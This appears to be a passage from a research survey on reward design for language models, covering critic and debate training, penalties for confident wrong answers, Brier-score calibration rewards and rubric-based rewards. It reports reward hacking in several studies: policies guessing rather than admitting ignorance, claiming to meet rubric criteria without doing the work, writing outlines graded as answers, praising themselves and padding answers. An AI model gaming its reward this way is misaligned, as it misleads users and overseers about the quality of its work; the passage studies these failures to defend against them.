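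Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training too. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and choosing those a weak judge rated highest. On programming problems, choosing more selectively raised the judge's ratings but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the loss, but also choosing the strongest critiques made no measurable difference. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, using a fixed critic worked no better than using none.

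The amount of optimization against the critic may explain the difference. Arcadia Alignment chose among at most 20 solutions at a time, on only 28 questions in its main experiments. Reinforcement learning gives a policy many more chances to find what a fixed critic misses, so an untrained critic that works at first may later fail.

Other designs have had less success. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which debate training made a model's answers more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test a form of debate meant to handle arguments too complicated for a judge to follow. They found that the incentives were misaligned even when the rewards matched the theory.

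Even DeepMind's result concerns correct answers more than sound reasoning. The researchers told the judge to assess the final answer and measured accuracy the same way, so a solution could win with flawed reasoning. They also did not ask people to check the solutions. Kirchner's team did, but trained with known answers. Nobody has yet shown that training against a critic, without known answers, makes a model's justifications easier for people to check.

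## Penalising confidence that proves wrong

A reward that counts only right answers encourages a model to guess when it has no good grounds for an answer. Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday and has no information about it. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, training favours an unsupported date over an admission of ignorance.

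Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive helps explain why language models still state plausible falsehoods. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers compete on these tests, where a model that guesses outranks an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Their argument is mainly about tests, but the same arithmetic applies to an outcome reward in training.

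Some ignorance is unavoidable. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But such a model often has usable information about its own uncertainty. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but they matched less closely afterwards.

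### A penalty for wrong answers

One remedy is to take away points for wrong answers and give zero for declining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and the answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − c × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). The threshold p must exceed for answering to be worthwhile is therefore 50% when c is 1, 75% when c is 3, and 90% when c is 9.

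Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty and the matching confidence threshold in the question, as some school and university entrance exams have done. A model can then adjust its answers to the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer will do best under some penalties, and one that rarely declines will do best under others. Kalai and colleagues also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a separate test for false claims has little influence if the main tests still reward guessing.

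A penalty can also teach a model to refuse too much. Suppose a model would get 70% of questions right but can't tell which ones. With c at 3, answering earns an average of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so its best policy is to refuse every question. If it can sort the questions into two equal groups, one that it gets right 95% of the time and one 45%, it can answer the first group, earning an average of 0.8 per question, and refuse the second. The penalty is useful only if the model can recognise at least some of its weak answers. Starting with a high penalty may be risky, because a policy that always refuses produces no right answers for training to reinforce.

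### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer in its AA-Omniscience benchmark, which asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals to answer.

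When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of 40 models, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It got 53% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version launched in October 2026, puts the rate at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Capable models therefore don't have to guess as often as Gemini 3 Pro did, although it isn't clear from the scores what Google changed.

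Other leading models still guess often. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the revised benchmark, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 69% of those it did not get right.

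By the same method, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. The table shows how the two models would score under different penalties if their answers stayed the same.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

Fable scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty, and Carbon scores much higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is at least as large as the reward for a right one. A developer who looks only at accuracy would choose Fable, which guesses more.

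The hallucination rate is also misleading by itself, because a model that declines to answer nearly every question will do well on it, however few it could answer correctly. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

A refusal threshold treats an answer that is 76% likely to be right the same as one that is 99% likely. The second remedy has the model give an answer along with a percentage, and bases part of the reward on how well the percentage fits the result. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

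correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The squared part is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade weather forecasts. The table shows the reward for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
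|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

An ordinary outcome reward averages 0.60 in every row, so it gives the model no reason to prefer one percentage to another. With the Brier term, the average reward is highest when the model honestly reports 60%. Understating confidence by 40 points lowers the reward exactly as much as overstating it by 40 points, so the model can't gain by hedging everything.

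In general, if the true chance is p, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting honest probabilities earns the most on average.

The correctness term is essential. If the reward were only −(q − correct)², a model that honestly stated 60% confidence would earn −0.24 on average, while one that gave an absurd answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, the highest possible reward. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, can be exploited this way.

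Under some proper scoring rules, a model can still get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose, even when the reward includes a correctness term. The logarithmic score penalises a model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model reports that confidence honestly, its expected reward is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is lower than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%. The Brier score avoids this because its largest possible penalty is no bigger than the reward for being right.

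### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also trained versions on maths problems and tested every version on tasks outside its training.

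Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence, with zero being a perfect score.

| Training task | Reward | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
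| HotpotQA | With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | Right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | With Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the training tasks, calibration improved a great deal with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained only for right answers on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.37 and was wrong 37% of the time, as would happen if it always gave 100% confidence. On new tasks, training only for right answers made calibration worse, while adding the Brier term resulted in roughly half the calibration error of training only for right answers.

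An error above 0.2 is still large. A model with an error of 0.2 might state 80% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

Low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful confidence. A model that is right 62% of the time could state 62% for every answer and have no calibration error, but this wouldn't tell a reader which answers to doubt. A second measure is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On HotpotQA this rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the trained model had learned to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent.

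Changing the reward reduced error more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When the researchers prompted the model rewarded only for right answers to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 without writing such an analysis.

In the maths experiment, the team trained one version to imitate 500 examples of another model's uncertainty analyses before reinforcement learning. This version had the best calibration of all, but its accuracy on new tasks was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the model before any of this training. The team suspects that the imitation stage made it forget other skills.

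In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the Brier score without reinforcement learning, training models directly on the probabilities they gave to each possible confidence figure from 0 to 100. The average calibration error across five datasets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model. The method doesn't reward the choice of answer, so the model has less to gain from deliberate errors.

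### Which scoring rule to use

Under any proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalise particular mistakes. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance loses 0.98 under the Brier score, and one who gave it 10% loses 0.81. Under the logarithmic score they lose 4.6 and 2.3, so the more extreme forecast doubles the loss.

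In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different scoring rule, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. Each version was given only information from before a cutoff date, and its reward depended on the later outcome. The loophole in the logarithmic score doesn't arise, because the model can't choose an event that is certain not to happen.

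On 965 further questions, the version trained with the logarithmic score had a calibration error of 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the Brier version and 0.110 for the untrained model. The Brier version was slightly better at ranking events by how likely they were. A version trained with a rule that concentrated on forecasts near 50% had a much higher calibration error, 0.095. Turtel and colleagues ran each rule only once in their main comparison, so the smaller differences may be chance.

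Reasoning length varied far more than forecast quality. The Brier version wrote an average of 1,089 tokens per forecast and the logarithmic version 454, though their Brier scores were almost identical. Of the five versions, the one with the worst forecasts wrote the most, averaging 2,692 tokens. Only the final probability affected the reward, so training did not directly encourage reasoning that was complete, clear or even relevant.

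### Reward models that favour high confidence

The scoring rules above need correct answers or known outcomes. In ordinary training on preference data, a reward model supplies the score, and it may have learned raters' dislike of hedging. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each answer, adding a random confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad.

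They tried two corrections. In the first, they trained the reward model further on pairs like these, so that it scored high confidence above low for answers raters had preferred and did the opposite for rejected answers. The second left the reward model alone and changed the calculation. The system removed the confidence statement, scored the answer to get r, and then gave the policy

r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

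where "average" is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains a point if the model states full confidence and loses a point if it states none. An answer 1 point below average does the reverse.

Neither correction needs an answer key, but the second isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of scoring 1 point above average and a 40% chance of scoring 1 point below. The average adjustment is 0.4 × (s − 0.5), which is highest when the model claims 100% confidence. The formula therefore rewards a model for predicting whether an answer will score above or below average and then overstating its confidence. It also treats a high score from the reward model as a sign that the answer is right, which is doubtful when raters couldn't check the answer.

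In practice, the calculation still cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.15 compared with ordinary training when a Llama model worked through school maths problems step by step, and accuracy rose from 73.9% to 76.4%. But the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one was only 0.56, so most of the improvement in calibration probably came from lower confidence overall. When the model had to answer the same problems without working through them, it got about a tenth right and its calibration error remained at 0.80.

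### A confidence figure is not a reason

A calibrated confidence score shows how far to trust an answer but doesn't give a reason to believe it. If a calibrated model gives 60% confidence for each of a hundred answers, about 40 will be wrong, and the scores don't show which. Someone who reads "23, with 99% confidence" in reply to the birthday problem can't check the answer from that, but could if the model showed the multiplication. The scores are useful for deciding which answers to check first.

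The Brier reward also doesn't depend on whether a derivation is sound or invented. A model that is rightly 99% sure of a remembered answer receives 0.98 on average whatever derivation it attaches, so the reward would not penalise the miracle steps that Mang and colleagues found in maths solutions.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried to bring the reasoning into the reward. Their model states one confidence for its answer and another for its reasoning. The reward starts with Damani and colleagues' formula and subtracts a penalty that depends on the result:

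- If the answer is right, the penalty grows with the squared gap between the two confidence figures.
- If the answer is wrong, it grows with the square of the confidence in the reasoning.

With a Qwen model trained on maths, calibration error on new tasks was 0.16 and accuracy was 47.3%. The Brier reward alone gave an error of 0.20 and an accuracy of 46.0%, while training on right answers only gave 0.50 and 47.6%. Another method, which combines confidence statements made throughout the reasoning, gave 0.22 and 47.0%.

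The two penalties give the model a reason to understate its confidence. If both have a weight of 1 and the true chance is 60%, the model earns the highest average reward by stating 48% for the answer and 29% for the reasoning. With weights of 0.1, the best confidence to state for the answer is 59%, so the distortion can be small. This pressure may improve calibration on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident, but it could cause needless hedging on familiar ones.

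Lee and Lee also offer rare evidence on whether calibration training improves the reasoning itself. Using an AI judge, they found that their method reduced shallow reasoning more than the other training methods did. It also brought confidence in the reasoning closer to the judge's assessments. They caution that the judge makes mistakes, and they did not have people check the reasoning.

Their reward encourages sound reasoning only indirectly, because it doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is correct. A model that reaches the right answer through faulty steps still earns the full reward if it claims 100% confidence in both its answer and its reasoning. Scoring its confidence in the reasoning against labels for the steps, like those that Lightman and colleagues collected, would penalise that claim.

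## Rubrics that list what a justified answer must contain

A developer can list in advance the reasons an answer should give and reward the model for each one it includes. An expert or a language model writes a rubric for each prompt, an AI judge marks every criterion as met or not met, and the weighted score becomes the reward. A rubric can include the exact step, fact or caveat that one answer needs, whereas NVIDIA's rater guidelines covered thousands of prompts.

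Rubrics are most useful for tasks such as medical advice and scientific explanation, where no program can check the answer. They can also catch flawed steps behind a correct answer, as in the maths experiment by Mang and colleagues. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) therefore treats rubric rewards and outcome rewards as complementary.

### How criteria become a score

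Suppose a developer writes this rubric for the birthday problem.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that 23 people are needed | +4 |
| Gives a reason, such as the chance that all 23 birthdays differ | +4 |
| States the assumption that all 365 birthdays are equally likely | +2 |
| Adds a factual claim without support | −5 |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

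(points for good criteria met + points for bad criteria avoided) / total points

where a penalty of −5 counts as 5 points. Now take the answer "You need 23 people, assuming 365 equally likely birthdays. Studies show that most people guess 183." It earns 4 points for the number and 2 for the assumption. It earns nothing for a reason, and nothing for avoiding the penalty, because it doesn't identify the studies. Its reward is 6/15, or 0.40. Adding the multiplication would raise this to 0.67, and also removing the sentence about studies would raise it to 1.

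HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, instead subtracts the penalties from the points earned and divides by only the positive points available. The same answer would score (6 − 5)/10, or 0.10. Both formulas rank the answers to a given prompt in the same order, but a blank answer scores 0.33 under the first formula and 0 under HealthBench's.

Either way, the reward depends on what the judge accepts. If the answer added only "A standard probability calculation confirms this" and the judge counted that as a reason, its reward would also rise to 0.67.

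### What the first experiments gained

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI tested the method on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, an OpenAI model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria had a weight of 0.9 and were worded positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so an answer earned the points by avoiding the pitfall. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the model being trained was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

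In the best version, the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall rating. The model trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's ordinary rating from 1 to 10. It scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Adding up the points for each criterion worked less well overall, although it makes the reward easier to audit. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

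A smaller experiment compared sources of rubrics, using HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

When models had a good answer to work from, they wrote rubrics about as useful as those written by people. Without a good answer, their rubrics were barely better than rating responses against a reference answer.

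GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and graded the main HealthBench results, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from the policy learning which errors GPT-4o-mini fails to detect. That can't explain the improvement on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has a known answer.

### Credit for reasons that are missing

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, measured how much of a rubric reward comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained the same Qwen model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the team calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the Qwen model had just begun to earn credit were rejected by all three panel models.

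With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. So late in training, most of the policy's apparent improvement was credit that the panel considered undeserved. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

HealthBench scores, which came from another model, followed a similar pattern. With the weak judge, they rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, they reached 31.9%. Training on the weak judge improved the model at first, but the reward kept rising after the improvement stopped.

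The panel can also be wrong. Its members agreed with medical and science experts only about as well as the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did, so some of the credit that this judge gave and the panel rejected may have been deserved. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed less well with the experts, so the large rise under that judge is more reliable evidence.

The team used a language model to sort more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 16.6% of cases, the answer made the main claim but left out a rationale, contrast or qualifier that the criterion required. For example, a judge might give credit for a recommendation when the criterion also required an explanation of why it was necessary. In another 17.9%, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made. In the largest group, at 32.9%, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. The strong judge made about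 a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

Rubric writers can split a criterion such as "recommends a scan and explains why" into two. This should help when an answer meets only half of the criterion, but a judge could still infer the explanation from the recommendation.

### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A policy can also learn to write that its answer contains what the rubric requires. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a model trained on science questions. A larger teacher model saw the rubrics and wrote answers intended to score as highly as possible. The smaller model learned to imitate those answers and was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a Qwen model as the judge.

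After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers without giving credit for such claims alone. This lowered the average score across all answers from 0.830 to 0.404.

One task was to derive the Boltzmann distribution for a physical system whose parts had to stay a minimum distance apart. This distribution gives the probability of each possible arrangement of the system at a given temperature. The model wrote that its answer presented a count of the arrangements, the partition function (a weighted sum over all allowed arrangements), and the final distribution, but it left out the derivation itself. It also wrote that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave the answer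 full marks. A model trained by another method wrote out formulas for the partition function and the distribution, and scored 0.648.

Such errors also leave the policy with less to learn from. For 41.2% of prompts, all eight sampled answers received full rubric credit, so the rubric score did not favor answers that gave a real derivation over answers that only claimed to have one.

The habit may have started with the teacher, whose answers could include claims of compliance alongside real content. In the other training method, the student wrote its own answers while the teacher, which could see the rubric, supplied probabilities for each next word. After the resulting model went through reinforcement learning, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its average score only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889.

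In a separate run of the first method, the researchers removed the teacher's instruction to maximise its score. The student then learned a different shortcut, writing outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance but did neither, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30 points. Regrading lowered this model's average from 0.677 to 0.362. Changing the teacher's instruction had not stopped the judge from grading descriptions of answers as if they were answers.

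Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a similar weakness in a controlled experiment, reported in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer praised itself. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training. A model trained without the bonus scored 47.4.

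On instruction-following tasks, the policy was clearly exploiting a bonus for particular words from about step 116, but it took until about step 478 to clearly exploit the self-praise bonus. A short trial run could miss this. Because the self-praise bonus was artificial, the experiment shows how a policy responds to a judge that rewards self-praise but doesn't measure how common such judges are.

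### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

A better judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with the version trained on medical prompts under the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

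The panel's ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, help explain the reversal.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other unwanted content. An extra paragraph that meets one criterion raises the reward even if it also contains a false claim that no criterion covers. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

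Answers that met more of the criteria for including specific content also tended to contain a larger number of false claims, but the share of claims that were false barely changed. This suggests that the policy was adding claims about as accurate as before, and made more errors because it made more claims. A reader who relies on each claim would still encounter more mistakes.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions for judging without a rubric. The panel had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for justified answers, but it disfavors the style that the rubrics had encouraged. On HealthBench prompts, overall quality fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

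One way to find a misleading criterion is to check whether answers that meet it seem better to someone who hasn't seen the criterion. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* when creating preference data. They had a language model write prompts where a criterion such as "cite primary sources" might matter, then collected 20 answers to each prompt. One judge scored how well each answer met the criterion, and another scored its overall quality without knowing the criterion.

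The researchers kept a prompt only if answers that met the criterion also had clearly higher overall scores. Within each prompt, they kept pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher both on the criterion and overall. Models trained on 20,000 such pairs did better on tests of instruction following and writing than models trained on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3.

This check would probably have excluded many cases like those Mahmoud and colleagues found, where an answer met more criteria but became worse overall. However, both judges were the same language model with different prompts, so both could easily miss the same falsehood. The tests also didn't measure whether the answers were better supported.

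### Quoting the evidence for each point

Wang, Shi and colleagues regraded the answers that contained claims of meeting the rubric, and required the judge to quote the passage that earned each credit. They then removed credit where the judge gave no quotation, or quoted only a heading or a request for content.

| Stage of regrading | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original judgement | 0.830 |
| New judgement, with instructions to ignore claims of compliance and quote support | 0.422 |
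| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

Almost all of the fall came from the new judgement. Checking the quotations afterwards made little difference, perhaps because a judge that has to find a quotation is already less likely to give undeserved credit. The new instructions both ruled out credit for bare claims and required quotations, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

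A quotation shows that the answer contains certain words, but the judge still has to decide whether they meet the criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues classified cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, and in 21.1% of them it had accepted text that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The judge could have quoted that text accurately. A false derivation can also contain as many quotable lines as a sound one.

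Wang, Shi and colleagues used the stricter grading to evaluate models, not to train a policy. A policy trained with rewards from such a judge might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote in support of each criterion.

### Deleting the evidence to see whether credit survives

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether judges' grades depend on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving general statements in place. As a control, they deleted general statements and left the required content. The judges then graded the edited answers.

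| Judge | Kept credit after losing required content | Kept credit after losing general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, deleting the required content reduced credit by only 11 points more than deleting general statements did. The difference was 25 points for GPT-5.4-mini. Some of the remaining credit might be legitimate if GPT-5.5 failed to delete all of the required content. Even so, the result suggests that these judges often give credit to answers that only sound as though they cover a point.

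In one case, a patient with a heart stent asked how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marked the criterion as met.

The deletion test is a good way to choose a judge before training. Using it during training would mean editing and regrading every answer, so Fan and Yoon used a check that takes less computation. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores from 0 to 1, for whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. An answer that reports the wrong sample size for a study contains the required information but doesn't satisfy the criterion, so it gets little or no credit. A cap also limits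 the total reward when claims elsewhere in the answer lack support.

Removing these evidence checks lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 1.22 points on the hardest part of HealthBench and by 2.59 points on a test of dental X-rays. These effects are modest and come from single training runs. The same judge also produced all three scores, so one flaw in its grading could affect all of them.

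Fan and Yoon therefore added a reward that doesn't rely on that judge's opinion. A small model reads only the policy's answer and uses it to answer multiple-choice questions about facts the answer should contain. The researchers kept only questions the small model couldn't answer without the policy's answer. An answer that merely claims to be complete would get no reward, because it gives the small model no information. But an answer could state all the facts without explaining how they support its conclusion, so the reward checks content better than reasoning.

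### Penalties for unsupported claims

Most rubric weight rewards what an answer includes, so an obvious fix is to add more negative criteria. Fan and Yoon's rubrics for PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical abstracts, had three positive and three negative criteria. The negative ones penalised unsupported claims, statements that contradicted or exaggerated the abstract, and a missing or generic rationale, but no comparison isolated the effect of these penalties. Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest negative criteria as a next step but did not test them.

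The birthday rubric shows why a penalty may fail with a weak judge. Suppose the policy adds a sham reason to an answer that contains no unsupported claims. This gains 4 points if the judge counts it as a reason and loses 5 if the judge marks it as unsupported. If the judge counts it 82% of the time, the rate at which GPT-4o-mini kept credit after deletion, it gains 3.28 points on average. The penalty outweighs this gain only if the judge applies it more than about 66% of the time, which is unlikely for a judge that accepts sham reasons so often.

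Negative criteria should work better for specific faults that a judge can recognise, such as inventing an eligibility rule for a treatment. A general ban on misleading statements requires the judge to know which statements are misleading. In the medical training run with the strong judge, the weighted share of positive criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The criteria about avoiding faults had too little weight for this to be a fair test of stronger penalties.

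### Revising the rubric before and during training

Developers can look for loopholes in a rubric before a policy learns to exploit them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write a bad answer that earned full marks. If a separate judge confirmed that the answer had a serious defect, another model revised the rubric. The revision counted only if the bad answer lost marks and a reviewer agreed that the revision left the valid criteria intact. The process ran for up to seven rounds.

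For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks. Adding a check for the location fixes the rubric.

Judging with the final rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. Longer rubrics don't explain the improvement, since the average number of criteria on one group of tests rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. Concrete bad answers were much more useful than asking a model to criticise its own rubric, as accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects without writing an answer that had them.

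Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons and kept their lead when the tests adjusted for length and style. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence about reward hacking. They didn't measure how often the policies made unsupported claims.

A fixed rubric can become outdated as the policy changes, so Fan and Yoon revised theirs during training. After each stage, the system gave more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often failed. A language model also rewrote ambiguous criteria. It might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", so that a remark about regional guidelines would no longer meet the criterion. The system accepted a rewrite only if it improved agreement with a reference panel on separate answers and kept the original meaning.

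Freezing both the wording and the weights lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's scores by 3.17 points on the hard HealthBench questions and 4.40 on the dental test. Both drops were larger than the effects of removing the evidence checks.

Fan and Yoon also trained a new model on the final rubric, keeping the rubric fixed throughout. This model achieved only 5.0% of the full method's gain on HealthBench and 20.7% on the dental test. They conclude that the sequence of revisions matters, because each version addresses the errors the policy is making at the time. That is plausible, but the new model also scored below one trained in the ordinary way with a fixed judge. With only one run of each, it isn't clear whether the final rubric is a poor one to start training with or the low score was due to chance.

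The size of the method's headline gains also depends on the baseline. On PubMedQA, it beat the standard training algorithm with a fixed judge by 6.0 to 20.4 points, but it beat the best alternative algorithm for each model by only 0.2 to 1.8 points.

### When the evidence is insufficient

A rubric can reward the wrong answer if its writer assumes the question has a definite answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) presents 169 tasks that each provide a few documents and require a conclusion those documents can't support. The honest answer explains what information is missing or in conflict.

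One task required a single percentage, without hedging, for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", treating the absence of trials as evidence of no effect, and further points for avoiding uncertain language. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents gave no such probability scored 36.

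Researchers tested rubrics written by 11 models by showing each rubric to an attacking model, which wrote an answer meant to score as highly as possible. An attack succeeded if the answer scored at least as high as an honest one and a checking model found that the answer broke the task's rules on what the evidence allowed. Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%.

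A generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers and penalised hedging failed on 64% of the difficult tasks, and seven of the 11 models did worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can show an attacker which unsupported claim to make.

Rubrics based on each task's own rules about the evidence never failed on the 45 difficult tasks. This shows that a rubric can reward an answer that honestly says the evidence doesn't settle the question. However, the checking model used the same rules, so the perfect result is partly due to that overlap.

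Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of evidence and penalise overclaiming helped only partly. Successful attacks fell from 36% to 22% for one model, from 42% to 36% for another and from 67% to 49% for a third. Only the last drop was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons. The rubric writer can apply such an instruction only if it first detects that the evidence is insufficient.

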